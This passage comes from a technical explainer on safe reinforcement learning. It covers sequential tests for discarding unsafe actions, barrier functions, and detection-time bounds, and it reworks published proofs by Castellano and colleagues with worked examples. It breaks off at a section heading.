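Castellano and colleagues tested the trade-off in simulations with 1,000 actions, whose damage rates they drew uniformly between 0 and 0.2. With a tolerated level of 0.1, about half of the actions were unsafe. They averaged the results over 16 runs at each setting. Larger values of α and ε lowered exposure, but the agent kept a smaller share of the safe actions. In the 2020 version, both measures eventually levelled off, as one would expect once the agent had found all the unsafe actions.

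The "share of safe actions kept" covers only actions with damage rates at or below $\mu-\varepsilon$. With a slack of 5 points, it leaves out the half of the safe actions in these simulations with rates between 5 and 10 per cent. If the agent ran for long enough, it would eventually discard all the safe actions with rates between 7.2 and 10 per cent, which are more than a quarter of the total. The agent can therefore score above 90 per cent on this measure and still discard many actions that meet the designer's stated tolerance.

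The simulations did not expose the error in the formula because most of the unsafe actions had damage rates well above the tolerated level. The 2020 paper has a histogram of testing times for the same settings as the main example here, and the observed mean is clearly below the published bound of 112 tries. This is expected, because the average testing time is between 47 and 61 tries when damage rates are spread evenly between 10 and 20 per cent. Castellano and colleagues explain the gap in the same way and add that the bound would become tight if every action had one of the two boundary rates. But an unsafe action at the boundary takes about 124 tries, so simulating that case would have shown that the bound was wrong.

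### From Wald to anytime-valid tests

The one-sided test is a test of power one, which means it stops with probability at most α if the null hypothesis ($H_0$ here) is true and with probability one if it is false. Agrawal and colleagues trace the theory to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967 and later papers by Robbins, Siegmund and Lai.

These tests are anytime-valid, which means that their error guarantee holds no matter how often the tester checks the data or when the tester stops. The error rate of an ordinary significance test applies only to a single look at a sample of fixed size. If the firm repeated an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level after every trip, it would eventually reject a route whose damage rate was exactly at the acceptable limit.

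A gambling game can explain why the sequential test has this property. A gambler starts with one coin and bets against the claim that a route's damage rate is at most 5 per cent. A breakage doubles her money, and a trip without one leaves her with 94.7 per cent of it. If the damage rate is exactly 5 per cent, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. If the rate is lower, she loses money on average. Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever multiplying her money by ten. The number of coins she holds is the test's likelihood ratio, and the firm drops the route when it reaches ten.

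This argument does not need the damage rate to be constant. The chance of a wrongful discard stays below 10 per cent even if the rate varies with the weather, as long as the rate never exceeds 5 per cent on any day, whatever happened before. The repaired bound for unsafe actions also holds if the rate varies but never falls below 10 per cent.

The firm takes longer to drop a route that starts well and then deteriorates, because a good record pushes Λ far below zero. After 1,000 trips at a damage rate of 2 per cent, Λ is around −39. If the rate then jumps to 20 per cent, the firm needs roughly another 440 trips to drop the route, compared with at most 31 on average if the rate had been 20 per cent from the start. Resetting Λ to zero whenever it goes negative would remove the delay, but the firm would then eventually drop every route on which parcels ever break.

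For some null hypotheses, every betting game of this kind is useless because the gambler's money can never increase. Agrawal and colleagues describe a more general tool, the e-process, a running measure of evidence whose average at any stopping time is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Every sequential test can be built from an e-process, even when these betting games fail. Agrawal and colleagues' own bounds assume independent observations from a fixed distribution.

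Castellano and colleagues write that the slack enables their test to end in finite time. At ε = 0 the two damage rates are the same, so Λ never moves. Other tests of power one don't need slack. Robbins and Siegmund, for example, developed a test in 1974 that averages the likelihood ratio over many possible alternatives instead of using just one. Agrawal and colleagues show that such tests can work for any data confined to a known range, which includes a damage signal. With a test of this kind, a route with a 9.9 per cent damage rate would have at least a 90 per cent chance of staying on the list, and the firm would still catch every route above 10 per cent in finite expected time.

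Without slack, the firm would have no upper limit on that time. With α = 0.1, detecting a damage rate of 20 per cent would take at least 52 trips on average. At 11 per cent it would take at least 4,265, and at 10.1 per cent more than 400,000. As the damage rate gets closer to the tolerated rate, the required number of trips grows faster than these figures show, by an extra factor that is the logarithm of a logarithm. Farrell proved this in 1964 for standard families of distributions, and Agrawal and colleagues extend it to much broader ones. Slack limits the wait because the agent compares μ with a clearly lower rate. At 11 per cent, a slack of 5 percentage points brings the average down to at most 107 trips.

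### Thresholding bandits and good-arm identification

Bandit researchers study a closely related problem without referring to safety. They ask which actions have an average payout above a known threshold. If the payout is 1 for an undamaged parcel and 0 for a broken one, the safe actions are those with an average payout above $1-\mu$.

*Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) compares several versions of the problem. In a thresholding bandit, the agent has a fixed number of trials and must sort the actions as accurately as it can. In good-arm identification, it can take as long as it needs but must reach a prescribed level of confidence. In 1-identification, the agent has to find only one action above the threshold, or report that there is none, and it must be right with probability at least $1-\delta$. Li and Cheung's examples include screening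 drug candidates for one effective enough to develop, and checking whether any substation in a power grid has voltage fluctuations beyond the safety limit.

Unlike the one-sided test, these methods can certify that an action is good. The firm could also do this by restoring Wald's lower threshold. For a route with a damage rate of 5 per cent, it would then decide after an average of at most about 183 trips. A route that breaks one parcel in ten would have a 5 per cent chance of being certified. But if the firm used certified routes forever without checking them again, its expected exposure would no longer be bounded.

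Li and Cheung note that an algorithm can give the right answer with the required probability and still have an infinite expected running time on some problems. This can happen because a small chance of an extremely long run can dominate the average. They therefore also require the expected time to be bounded whenever the best action is at least some fixed distance from the threshold. This distance plays a role similar to that of slack.

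If no action is above the threshold, the agent has to rule out every action. The number of trials is roughly $\log(1/\delta)$ times the sum of $2/\Delta_a^2$ over all actions, where $\Delta_a$ is the distance of action $a$ from the threshold. Several existing algorithms come close to this number.

The case where some actions qualify took longer to settle. Li and Cheung's earlier algorithm, from *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2025), is nearly optimal if exactly one action qualifies. One older guarantee contained a term that grows with the square of the number of actions. Another became infinite if two actions had the same mean, and a third became infinite if an action's mean was exactly at the threshold.

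The 2026 paper gives upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, however many actions qualify. Number the actions from best to worst, with means $m_1 \ge m_2 \ge \dots$, and call the threshold $m_0$. The number of trials is then roughly the smallest value, over the qualifying actions $j$, of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(m_j-m_0)^2} + \frac{1}{j}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\max\{(m_j-m_a)^2,\,(m_a-m_0)^2\}}.$$

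The first term is the time needed to confirm that an action as good as the $j$-th best is above the threshold. The sum is the time needed to find such an action, and it has a factor of $1/j$ because good actions are easier to find when there are more of them. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, each a distance Δ above or below the threshold. If only one is above it, the sum is about $251/\Delta^2$. If half are above it, the sum drops to $1.25/\Delta^2$. Li and Cheung's algorithm gets close to this total time by alternating between several searches.

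A real route might have to meet limits on lateness and fuel use as well as breakages. *Multi-thresholding Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (2025) covers actions that must exceed several thresholds at once. The leading term in the number of trials its algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with the number of thresholds. The one-sided test can also be extended to several limits with a similarly small increase in trials. If each kind of harm has its own yes-or-no signal, the agent can run one test per signal, divide α by the number of signals and discard an action when any of its tests crosses the threshold.

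These methods differ from the safety test mainly in which trials they count. Good-arm identification counts every trial equally, so the aim is to reach an answer quickly, whereas exposure counts only trials on unsafe actions. The order in which the agent tests its actions doesn't change the average exposure by the end of the search, because each test depends only on that action's own results. An agent that concentrates on the most suspicious actions therefore finishes sooner without more total exposure, although more of the harm comes early. This assumes that damage shows up in the same trial as the action that caused it, so that the agent knows which record to update.

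## What if the harm comes several steps after the action?

When damage is delayed, the last action before it may not be the one to avoid. In the earlier sledge example, an agent that applied the first-damage rule separately in each state would delete every steering move near the wall but keep pushing the sledge off at the top. It has to trace the crash back to the decision that made it possible.

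In the journal paper, Castellano and colleagues ask for the policy that earns the most reward among those that never cause damage:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\,\middle|\,S_0=s\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}D_{t+1}=0\,\middle|\,S_0=s\right)=1.$$

The discount factor applies to the reward but not to the damage, so a crash on the thousandth step is as unacceptable as one on the first. The constraint is equivalent to requiring zero damage with probability one at every step. Castellano and colleagues use this step-by-step version because a single damage event can show that an action violates it. A constraint on expected damage would instead lead to methods that adjust a penalty gradually.

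### The barrier function and the separation principle

The barrier function turns the constraint into a number. It uses $\log(1-D)$, which is 0 when there is no damage and minus infinity when there is. For a given policy π, add up these terms over the whole future and take the average:

$$B^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\log(1-D_{t+1})\,\middle|\,S_0=s,\,A_0=a\right].$$

Any chance of damage makes the average −∞, so $B^{\pi}(s,a)$ is 0 if π is certain to avoid damage after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and −∞ otherwise. The optimal barrier function $B^*(s,a)$ is the maximum of $B^{\pi}(s,a)$ over all policies, so it is 0 if some policy is certain to avoid damage from there, and −∞ otherwise.

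Now let $Q_R^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward, ignoring damage, and let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the same quantity with the $\log(1-D)$ terms added inside the average. The separation principle is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q_R^{\pi}(s,a)+B^{\pi}(s,a).$$

There are two cases to check. If π never causes damage after $(s,a)$, every logarithm is 0 with probability one, so $B^\pi$ is 0 and the two reward terms agree. If π might cause damage, $B^\pi$ is −∞. The rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so the total reward is finite and cannot cancel the −∞, and both sides are −∞. (Castellano and colleagues print the identity with $Q^\pi$ on both sides, which is true for the same reason, since adding the barrier a second time changes nothing.)

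The principle lets an agent learn $B^*$ from the damage signal alone, without knowing its later goals. Once the agent has learned the table, it can restrict itself to state-action pairs with the value 0. Any policy that does so from a safe state is safe, because these pairs cannot cause immediate damage and every state they can lead to offers another pair with the value 0.

An agent can also learn safety and reward from the same trials. Castellano and colleagues combine the barrier with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward for every pair and adjusts the estimate slightly after each trial. Their version adds the barrier value to the estimate after every update, which permanently removes the unsafe pairs. The agent finishes removing them after a finite time, while its reward estimates for the other pairs keep improving indefinitely as they converge.

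### Tracing the update by hand

The agent starts with a barrier table full of zeros. After trying action $a$ in state $s$, seeing damage signal $d$ and arriving in state $s'$, it applies the update

$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\log(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

The agent marks a state-action pair by changing its entry from 0 to −∞. It does this when the trial causes damage or leads to a state in which the agent has already marked every action.

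Suppose the sledge problem has four states with two actions each. At the summit, the agent can walk down to the valley or ride. Riding takes it to the slope, where steering either left or right leads to the bend. At the bend, steering either way hits a wall with probability one half, and the agent ends up in the valley whether or not it crashes. Both actions in the valley are harmless and keep the agent there. Riding looks harmless because it never causes damage by itself.

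The agent can try any pair it likes, as in a simulator. One possible run is:

| Try | State and action | Damage | Next state | Best value there | New value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summit, ride | 0 | Slope | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bend, left | 1 | Valley | 0 | −∞ |
| 3 | Slope, left | 0 | Bend | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Summit, walk | 0 | Valley | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Bend, right | 0 | Valley | 0 | 0 |
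| 6 | Bend, right | 1 | Valley | 0 | −∞ |
| 7 | Slope, right | 0 | Bend | −∞ | −∞ |
| 8 | Slope, left | 0 | Bend | −∞ | −∞ |
| 9 | Summit, ride | 0 | Slope | −∞ | −∞ |

On the third try the agent learns nothing, because steering right at the bend still looks safe. After the sixth it knows that the bend is a trap, and it extends this knowledge back one state at a time. It marks riding as unsafe on the ninth try, without having followed a ride to a crash. Eight of the nine tries were on unsafe state-action pairs, so exposure is 8, but only two caused damage.

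The agent never marks a safe pair. Suppose all its marks so far are correct. A safe pair cannot cause damage, so $\log(1-d)$ is 0. Every state the pair can lead to has at least one safe action, which the agent has not marked, so the last term is also 0. The pair's entry therefore stays at 0. The first table has no marks, so by induction the marks are always correct.

Starting from zeros is essential. The optimal barrier satisfies the equation

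$$B^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1-D_{t+1})+\max_{a'}B^*(S_{t+1},a')\,\middle|\,S_t=s,\,A_t=a\right],$$

but so does a table that has −∞ everywhere. An agent that began with that table would consider the whole world unsafe and never find out otherwise.

The argument also depends on a reliable damage signal, even more than it did for bandits. If a courier firm gets a false alarm about one route, it loses only that route. In the sledge example, one false alarm for each of the two valley actions would make the valley look like a trap. The agent would then mark walking as unsafe too, and end up with no safe action anywhere.

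### How far damage can trail behind the choice

The detection time depends on how many times the agent has to carry information back in this way. To measure this, sort the unsafe states into layers:

- $U_1$ contains the states in which every action might cause damage at once.
- $U_2$ contains the remaining states in which every action either might cause damage at once or might lead into $U_1$.
- $U_3$ contains the remaining states in which every action either might cause damage at once or might lead into $U_1$ or $U_2$, and so on until a step adds no new states.

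The unions of these layers are nested, and the largest contains every unsafe state. The lag $L$ is the number of layers. After an unsafe choice, there is some chance of damage within $L$ further steps, whatever the agent does next. In the example, $U_1$ is the bend and $U_2$ is the slope, so $L$ is 2. The summit belongs to neither because walking is safe.

If the agent keeps trying all the pairs it has not marked, it eventually finds every unsafe pair, because it can work through the layers in order. It can mark the pairs in $U_1$ from damage alone. Once it has marked all of those, it can mark the pairs in $U_2$, and so on up to the unsafe actions in safe states.

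### The theorem and its proof

The theorem in the journal paper is about an agent with query access, meaning that it can try any pair at will. At each step, it picks uniformly from the pairs that it has not yet marked. If ρ is a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities in the environment, the expected detection time satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le (L+1)\,\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\rho}\,\log\bigl(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+1\bigr),$$

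where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. We can write $n$ for their product, the number of pairs.

The proof first changes the agent's sampling so that it draws from all pairs, rather than only the unmarked ones, and ignores any marked pair it draws. The draws it keeps have the same probabilities as before, but the full sequence of draws no longer depends on what the agent has found.

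Castellano and colleagues then compare this agent with a slower one that receives the same draws. The slower agent must mark every pair in $U_1$ before any in $U_2$, and so on, ending with the unsafe actions in safe states. The ordinary agent has always marked every pair that the slower one has, and possibly more, so the slower agent's detection time is an upper bound on the ordinary agent's.

For the slower agent, each stage is a bandit problem with zero tolerance. The machines are the pairs on its list, and the unsafe machines are the unsafe pairs of the current layer. Each try of such a pair gives a chance of at least ρ of marking it, because the pair might cause damage or might lead into an earlier layer, which the agent has already marked completely. If the layer has $m_l$ unsafe pairs, the sum from the bandit section shows that the stage takes at most $(n/\rho)H_{m_l}$ tries on average,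 where $H_m$ is again the harmonic number. Adding up the $L+1$ stages gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le\frac{n}{\rho}\sum_{l=1}^{L+1}H_{m_l}\le (L+1)\,\frac{n}{\rho}\,H_n.$$

For the sledge, $n$ is 8 and ρ is 0.5. The three stages have 2, 2 and 1 unsafe pairs, so the sum gives 64 tries and the theorem's formula gives 105. The exact average is 34 tries: 8 to mark the first pair at the bend, another 14 for the second, then 3 and 5 for the two pairs on the slope, and 4 for riding. Castellano and colleagues call their bound loose and say its purpose is to show that the time is finite.

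### Three problems in the proof

The last step of the published proof repeats the mistake in the bandit formula, replacing $H_n$ with $\log(n+1)$ instead of $1+\log n$. For 1,000 pairs, $H_n$ is 7.49, $\log(n+1)$ is 6.91 and $1+\log n$ is 7.91.

Here, however, the printed result still holds, because the proof is loose elsewhere. It allows for $n$ unsafe pairs in every stage, although there are only $n$ across all the stages. With a lag of at least 1, there are at least two stages, so the average stage has at most $n/2$ unsafe pairs. The harmonic numbers grow ever more slowly, so the average of the $H_{m_l}$ is at most $H_{n/2}$, which is less than $\log(n+1)$. With a lag of 0, there is a single stage, and the exact bandit sum is again below the printed formula.

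The condition on ρ is a more serious problem. The theorem requires only that every non-zero *transition* probability is at least ρ. Suppose a machine has a single state and two settings, one harmless and one that causes damage once in a million uses. Both settings lead back to the same state with probability 1, so ρ can be 1. The formula then gives about two tries, but an agent that picks a setting at random each time needs two million on average.

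The proof also needs ρ to be a lower bound on every non-zero probability of damage. Castellano and colleagues ensure this in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* by assuming that the lower bound covers each combination of next state and damage signal. In *Assured RL*, they assume that damage always sends the agent to a special final state, so the probability of damage is itself a transition probability and the problem doesn't arise.

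The published definition of the layers also has a gap. Castellano and colleagues put a state in the first layer if every action might cause damage, and in a later layer if every action might lead to an earlier one. A state where one action might cause damage and the only other action might lead to an earlier layer is unsafe, but it fits neither description. The definition above includes such states by letting each action be dangerous in either way.

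The gap can make the formula wrong. In one example, an agent moves among a hundred rooms in a row and a courtyard where nothing bad ever happens. Both actions in room 1 cause damage. In every other room, one action causes damage and puts the agent in the courtyard, while the other takes it to the next lower room without harm. By the published definition, only room 1 is in a layer and the lag is 1. With 202 pairs and ρ = 1, the formula gives about 2,150 tries. But the agent needs at least 5,148 tries on average, because it has to mark the harmless-looking actions one room at a time, from the bottom up. With the repaired layers, the lag is 100 and the bound is valid, though about twenty times larger than necessary here.

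These corrections come from reworking the proof. With them, the theorem holds as printed, and the expected detection time is finite for every finite environment.

### What this means for exposure

Exposure grows by at most one per try and stops growing once the agent has marked every unsafe pair. Expected exposure is therefore no larger than expected detection time, and Castellano and colleagues give the same formula for both. The bound is crude because it counts every try during the search as unsafe. In the sledge example, about half the tries are on unsafe pairs, and expected exposure is 17.5.

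The amount of actual harm has a better bound, which doesn't depend on ρ or the lag. After each damage event, the agent marks the pair that caused it and never tries that pair again. The number of damage events is therefore at most the number of pairs that can cause damage directly. In the sledge example, the agent crashes exactly twice, however unlucky it is. With delayed harm, much of the exposure is steps that only lead towards danger.

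In *Assured RL*, the agent also ends an episode as soon as it reaches a state in which it has marked every action, and records this as damage. This prevents further crashes in a known trap, but only if the system can be stopped in time. A designer can reset a sledge halfway down a slope in a simulation but not in reality.

### Is learning safety cheaper than learning a good policy?

Castellano and colleagues claim that finding all the unsafe pairs takes far fewer samples than learning a nearly optimal policy. For the cost of a nearly optimal policy, they cite Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, who also assume query access. For rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues show that an agent can get within η of the best achievable value using roughly

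$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\eta^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do substantially better in the worst case, because this matches a lower bound that Azar and others proved in 2013.

Take 1,000 pairs, a lag of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two costs are:

| Probability floor ρ | Accuracy η | Samples to find all unsafe pairs | Samples for a policy within η of the best |
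|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 6 × 10⁵ | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 6 × 10⁵ | 10⁷ |

If no relevant event is rarer than one in a hundred, learning safety takes less than a hundred-thousandth as many samples as learning the policy. If some events happen only once in a hundred million tries, it takes about six times as many. The two require the same number of samples when ρ is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 17 million. The logarithms don't change the overall comparison. At 95 per cent confidence, they multiply the safety figure by about 28 and the policy figure by about 17.

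The second row reflects a real difficulty, not just a loose bound. Under an almost-sure constraint, the agent has to find even very rare harmful transitions. If an action causes damage once in a hundred million tries, the agent needs that many tries on average to see any damage, or about 10¹¹ in total if it spreads its tries over 1,000 pairs. The reward learner is faster because it can ignore a transition that rare. Missing it changes the value of a policy by at most about 0.0001, far less than the permitted error of 0.1.

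The size of the advantage also depends on how accurate the policy has to be. With rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, so an accuracy of 0.1 means an error of one part in a thousand. In the last row of the table, the allowed error is one part in ten, and the advantage falls from a factor of about 170,000 to about 17. The claim therefore holds when dangerous events are fairly common and the reward has to be close to the maximum, but not in general.

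An agent that has to do something useful must learn a good policy as well as what is safe, so learning safety takes additional samples. But it can save more samples than it uses, as Castellano and colleagues point out, because the agent can then search for a good policy among fewer states and actions. In the first row, if half of the pairs turned out to be unsafe, removing them would save about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples, and identifying them would take less than a million.

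### Allowing a budget of damage

Some damage may be acceptable if the total stays within a fixed limit. A delivery robot might be able to take three knocks before it needs repair. The designer then requires that, with probability one, no run causes more than $b_0$ units of damage.

Castellano and colleagues reduce this to the zero-tolerance problem by adding the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at $b_0$ and falls by one with each damage event. They define a new damage signal, which is 1 only if damage occurs when the budget is zero. This signal stays at zero exactly when the agent stays within its budget, so the barrier function, the separation principle and the detection-time theorem all apply to the larger problem. A rule that depends only on the current state and remaining budget can achieve the highest possible reward.

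This requires $b_0+1$ copies of every state, so a budget of three makes the barrier table four times as large. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano and colleagues avoid the extra copies by storing one number for each pair, the smallest budget with which it is safe. More budget never makes a safe pair unsafe, so this number contains everything the larger table would. It satisfies

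$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Bigl[\mathbf 1_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Bigr],$$

where the maximum covers every state $s'$ that can follow, and $\mathbf 1_d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if damage is possible on the way there and 0 otherwise. The agent assumes the worst about chance (the maximum) and the best about its own later choices (the minimum).

In the sledge example, steering at the bend requires a budget of 1, because damage is possible there and the valley requires no budget. Steering on the slope and riding also require 1, and walking requires 0. An agent can therefore ride down if it has one unit of budget, but must walk if it has none.

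The designer can compute these numbers by starting with zero for every pair and applying the equation repeatedly until nothing changes. Starting from zero matters here too, because adding 1 to every number in a solution gives another solution. The numbers for pairs that need an infinite budget keep rising, but the designer can stop counting once a number exceeds $b_0$.

The calculation uses only which events are possible, not how likely they are, so the agent has to see each possible combination of next state and damage signal just once. Trying each state-action pair $(1/\rho)\log(2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/\delta)$ times is enough to see them all with probability $1-\delta$, whatever the lag. With 250 states, four actions, ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,600 tries per pair.

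Ignoring probabilities also makes the constraint very strict over long periods. If a robot runs for ever and has a one-in-a-million chance of a knock every hour, whatever it does, it cannot guarantee staying within any finite budget of knocks. Castellano and colleagues assume that every run eventually ends, but the problem remains if there is no fixed limit on a run's length.

In other settings, the strict limit doesn't lower the average reward. Castellano and colleagues also consider a version of the earlier two-move example in which going left, the move that earns the reward, causes damage only 60 per cent of the time. With a budget of five, the agent goes left until it has taken five units of damage, earning 8.3 rewards on average and never fewer than five. An agent that has a limit of five on *average* damage and no memory of past damage goes left with probability 0.89 each time. It also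 earns 8.3 on average, but it earns nothing in about one run in nine and takes more than five units of damage in a third of its runs.

### Experiments with a maze and a robot

In the earlier maze test from *Assured RL*, collisions levelled off for the agents with a barrier but not for those using standard Q-learning. The number of steps to the goal fell at a similar rate in both groups, so avoiding the walls did not slow learning the route. The test provides little evidence about delayed harm, because an agent in the corridor can always move along it without touching a wall. This means there are no traps and the lag is 0. The standard agents also had nearly the same information as the agents with a barrier, because the reward of minus infinity for a collision permanently gave that move the worst possible value in their tables. Excluding such moves from their random exploration would have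 removed most of the difference.

In a harder test in the journal paper, Castellano and colleagues simulate a robot driving at half a metre per second around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot chooses a new heading every half-second, but it completes only about 40 per cent of the turn before the next choice. If it is close to a wall and facing it, it will crash whatever heading it chooses, so in this test damage can come after the decision that caused it.

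Position and angle vary continuously, so Castellano and colleagues divide them into a grid of 21 × 21 × 8 = 3,528 states. With eight possible headings, this gives 28,224 pairs of state and heading. The theorem does not directly cover such a grid, because what happens after an action also depends on where the robot is within its cell.

The robot learned its barrier first, with no goal to reach. In each of two million episodes, it started at a random place and picked random actions from those it had not marked, until it crashed or had taken 100 steps. Castellano and colleagues then gave it the task of driving from one corner to a target in another and compared it with a standard Q-learning agent, which lost 100 points for each crash and gained 100 for reaching the target.

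After 20,000 episodes of training on the task, the robot with the barrier reached the target in all 100 test runs, while the standard agent reached it in 49. After 50,000 episodes, the standard agent still succeeded in 49 runs. The robot with the barrier also usually took fewer steps, even though it kept further away from the obstacle.

But the robot with the barrier had two million preparatory episodes, forty times as many as the standard agent had in total, even by the later checkpoint. The experiment shows how useful a barrier is once the robot has one, but not that learning it saves time on a single task, because a standard agent with the same amount of practice might have done much better. Since the barrier doesn't depend on the reward, the robot could reuse it for any other target in the same room, so those two million episodes would help with every task it learned there.

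## Which features of the environment make learning slow?

The detection-time bound for delayed harm grows with the number of state-action pairs, the rarity of the events that reveal danger, and the lag. But the bound is for the barrier learner from the sledge example, and a better algorithm might not be slowed by all three. It also leaves out the time needed to reach a state, because it assumes query access.

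### Rare harm

If the damage signal is the only evidence, no method can find rare harm quickly. Suppose a pair causes damage with probability $p$ at each try. Until the first damage event, its record looks exactly like that of a harmless pair. If the agent discards a harmless pair with probability at most α, the probability that it discards the damaging one within $n$ tries is at most

$$1-(1-p)^n+\alpha.$$

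The first two terms give the probability that damage has occurred by then. The α covers discards without any damage, which are no more likely than they would be for a harmless pair. To catch the damaging pair with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent therefore needs at least about

$$\frac{1}{p}\log\frac{1}{\alpha+\delta}$$

tries. With α and δ both at 5 per cent, that is 230 tries for a damage rate of one in a hundred and 2.3 million for one in a million. The first-damage rule needs about 300 and 3 million, so a cleverer test could save less than a quarter. An agent can do much better only if it has other evidence, such as a sensor that reports how close the sledge came to the wall.

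So no fixed number of trials is enough for every environment of a given size. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for safety requirements using a standard criterion called PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). An agent meets this criterion if, with high probability, the number of times its current policy is noticeably worse than the best one stays below some limit. The limit can depend on the number of states and actions and on the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the transition probabilities.

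A machine with two settings shows why this is impossible. One setting is harmless, and the other causes damage with probability $p$ at each use. If the machine runs forever, the second setting is certain to cause damage eventually, however small $p$ is. But for any limit on the number of trials, $p$ can be so small that the agent will probably see no damage within that limit, and until it sees damage it can only guess which setting is harmless. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for requirements that cover an infinite future, such as "never hit a wall" or "keep returning to the charger". Castellano and colleagues' bound does not contradict this because it depends on ρ.

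Prior knowledge can restore a guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier methods that rely on a known minimum for the non-zero transition probabilities, which the agent uses to decide when it can stop looking. Fu and Topcu's 2014 method instead requires a list of the possible transitions. At zero tolerance, if such a list also identified the transitions that can cause damage, the designer could compute the whole barrier from it without any learning.

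### The number of pairs

Suppose exactly one of 100 pairs is unsafe, each is equally likely to be the unsafe one, and the unsafe pair causes damage one time in ten. An agent that picks pairs at random needs 1,000 tries on average to find it. Trying the pairs in turn is the best possible method, and it takes about 950. Having more pairs therefore slows down every method, as long as trying one pair gives no information about the others.

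This applies to an agent that must find every unsafe pair. If an agent needs only one safe way to do its job, it can leave most pairs untested, like the courier firm that kept using the first harmless route it found.

### Lag and forgotten observations

The effect of lag is different, because much of it comes from the algorithm. Take 100 pairs again, five of them unsafe. The unsafe pairs belong to five trap states with one action each. Suppose first that each unsafe pair causes damage directly with probability 0.1. The barrier learner, choosing at random from the pairs it has not marked, finds all five after an average of

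$$\frac{1}{0.1}\left(\frac{100}{5}+\frac{99}{4}+\frac{98}{3}+\frac{97}{2}+\frac{96}{1}\right)\approx 2{,}219$$

queries. Now arrange the traps in a chain. Only the bottom one can cause damage, again with probability 0.1. Each of the others leads to the trap below it with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a safe state. The agent can now mark only one pair at a time, starting from the bottom, so the average is

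$$\frac{1}{0.1}\,(100+99+98+97+96)=4{,}900.$$

The barrier learner is slower here because it doesn't store the transitions it observes. If the agent moves from the third trap to the second before it has marked the second, the table doesn't change and the agent has to observe the same transition again later.

An agent could instead keep a list of every transition it has observed. After each query, it would go through the list and mark any pair that has caused damage or led to a state with no unmarked actions, repeating this until it found nothing new to mark. It would then need to see one revealing transition for each unsafe pair, in any order. If it drew from all 100 pairs, each missing transition would have a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing per query, so collecting all five would take an average of 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 2,283 queries. The exact average is slightly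 lower because the agent skips the pairs it has already marked:

| Arrangement and learner | Average queries | Average exposure | Damage events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct damage, barrier learner | 2,219 | 50 | 5 |
| Chain, barrier learner | 4,900 | 150 | 1 |
| Chain, learner that stores transitions | 2,256 | 87 | 1 |

The same argument works for any finite environment. With $n$ pairs, $m$ of them unsafe, the expected detection time is at most

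$$\frac{n}{\rho}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m\right),$$

where ρ is again a lower bound on the probability of each possible combination of next state and damage signal. Unlike the published bound, this one doesn't depend on the lag. To see why it holds, note that every unsafe pair either can cause damage or can lead to an earlier layer of unsafe states. Once the agent has seen one such event for each unsafe pair, going through its list marks the layers in order. Like the barrier learner, it never marks a safe pair.

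This bound is derived here and does not appear in the journal paper, but *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* uses the same idea in its calculation for damage budgets, which collects the possible transitions before computing the table. In the earlier example with a hundred rooms and a courtyard, the barrier learner needs at least 5,148 tries on average, while an agent that stores transitions could finish in 202, one for each pair.

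In the chain, the agent still has an exposure of 87 instead of 50, because it keeps trying pairs that it cannot yet recognise as unsafe. Even so, both learners are far quicker than an agent that judges the top trap by whether a crash follows. That agent would fall all the way down the chain and end in damage with probability 0.1⁵, so it would need 100,000 tries of the top trap alone.

Reinforcement learning agents often reuse stored observations, a technique called experience replay. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, prove that it helps when important transitions are rare. Their example is an environment with two parts joined by a rarely used link. The agent runs for at least 20,000 steps, long enough to explore both parts, but probably crosses the link only once in each direction. With probability at least one half, ordinary Q-learning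 then ends with at least one value far from correct, because what it learned in one part has not spread to the other. Replaying the stored transitions can bring all the values close to correct, also with probability at least one half.

In Szlak and Shamir's experiments on 20 × 20 grids, replay reduced the number of real steps but increased the total number of updates. Part of the reason is that an agent replaying its memory learns from the transition frequencies stored there, which differ from the true ones. A barrier learner avoids this problem because the barrier depends only on which transitions are possible. Replaying a transition, however often, cannot make the learner mark a safe state-action pair as unsafe unless the environment has changed since the transition was recorded.

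### Getting to the unsafe pair

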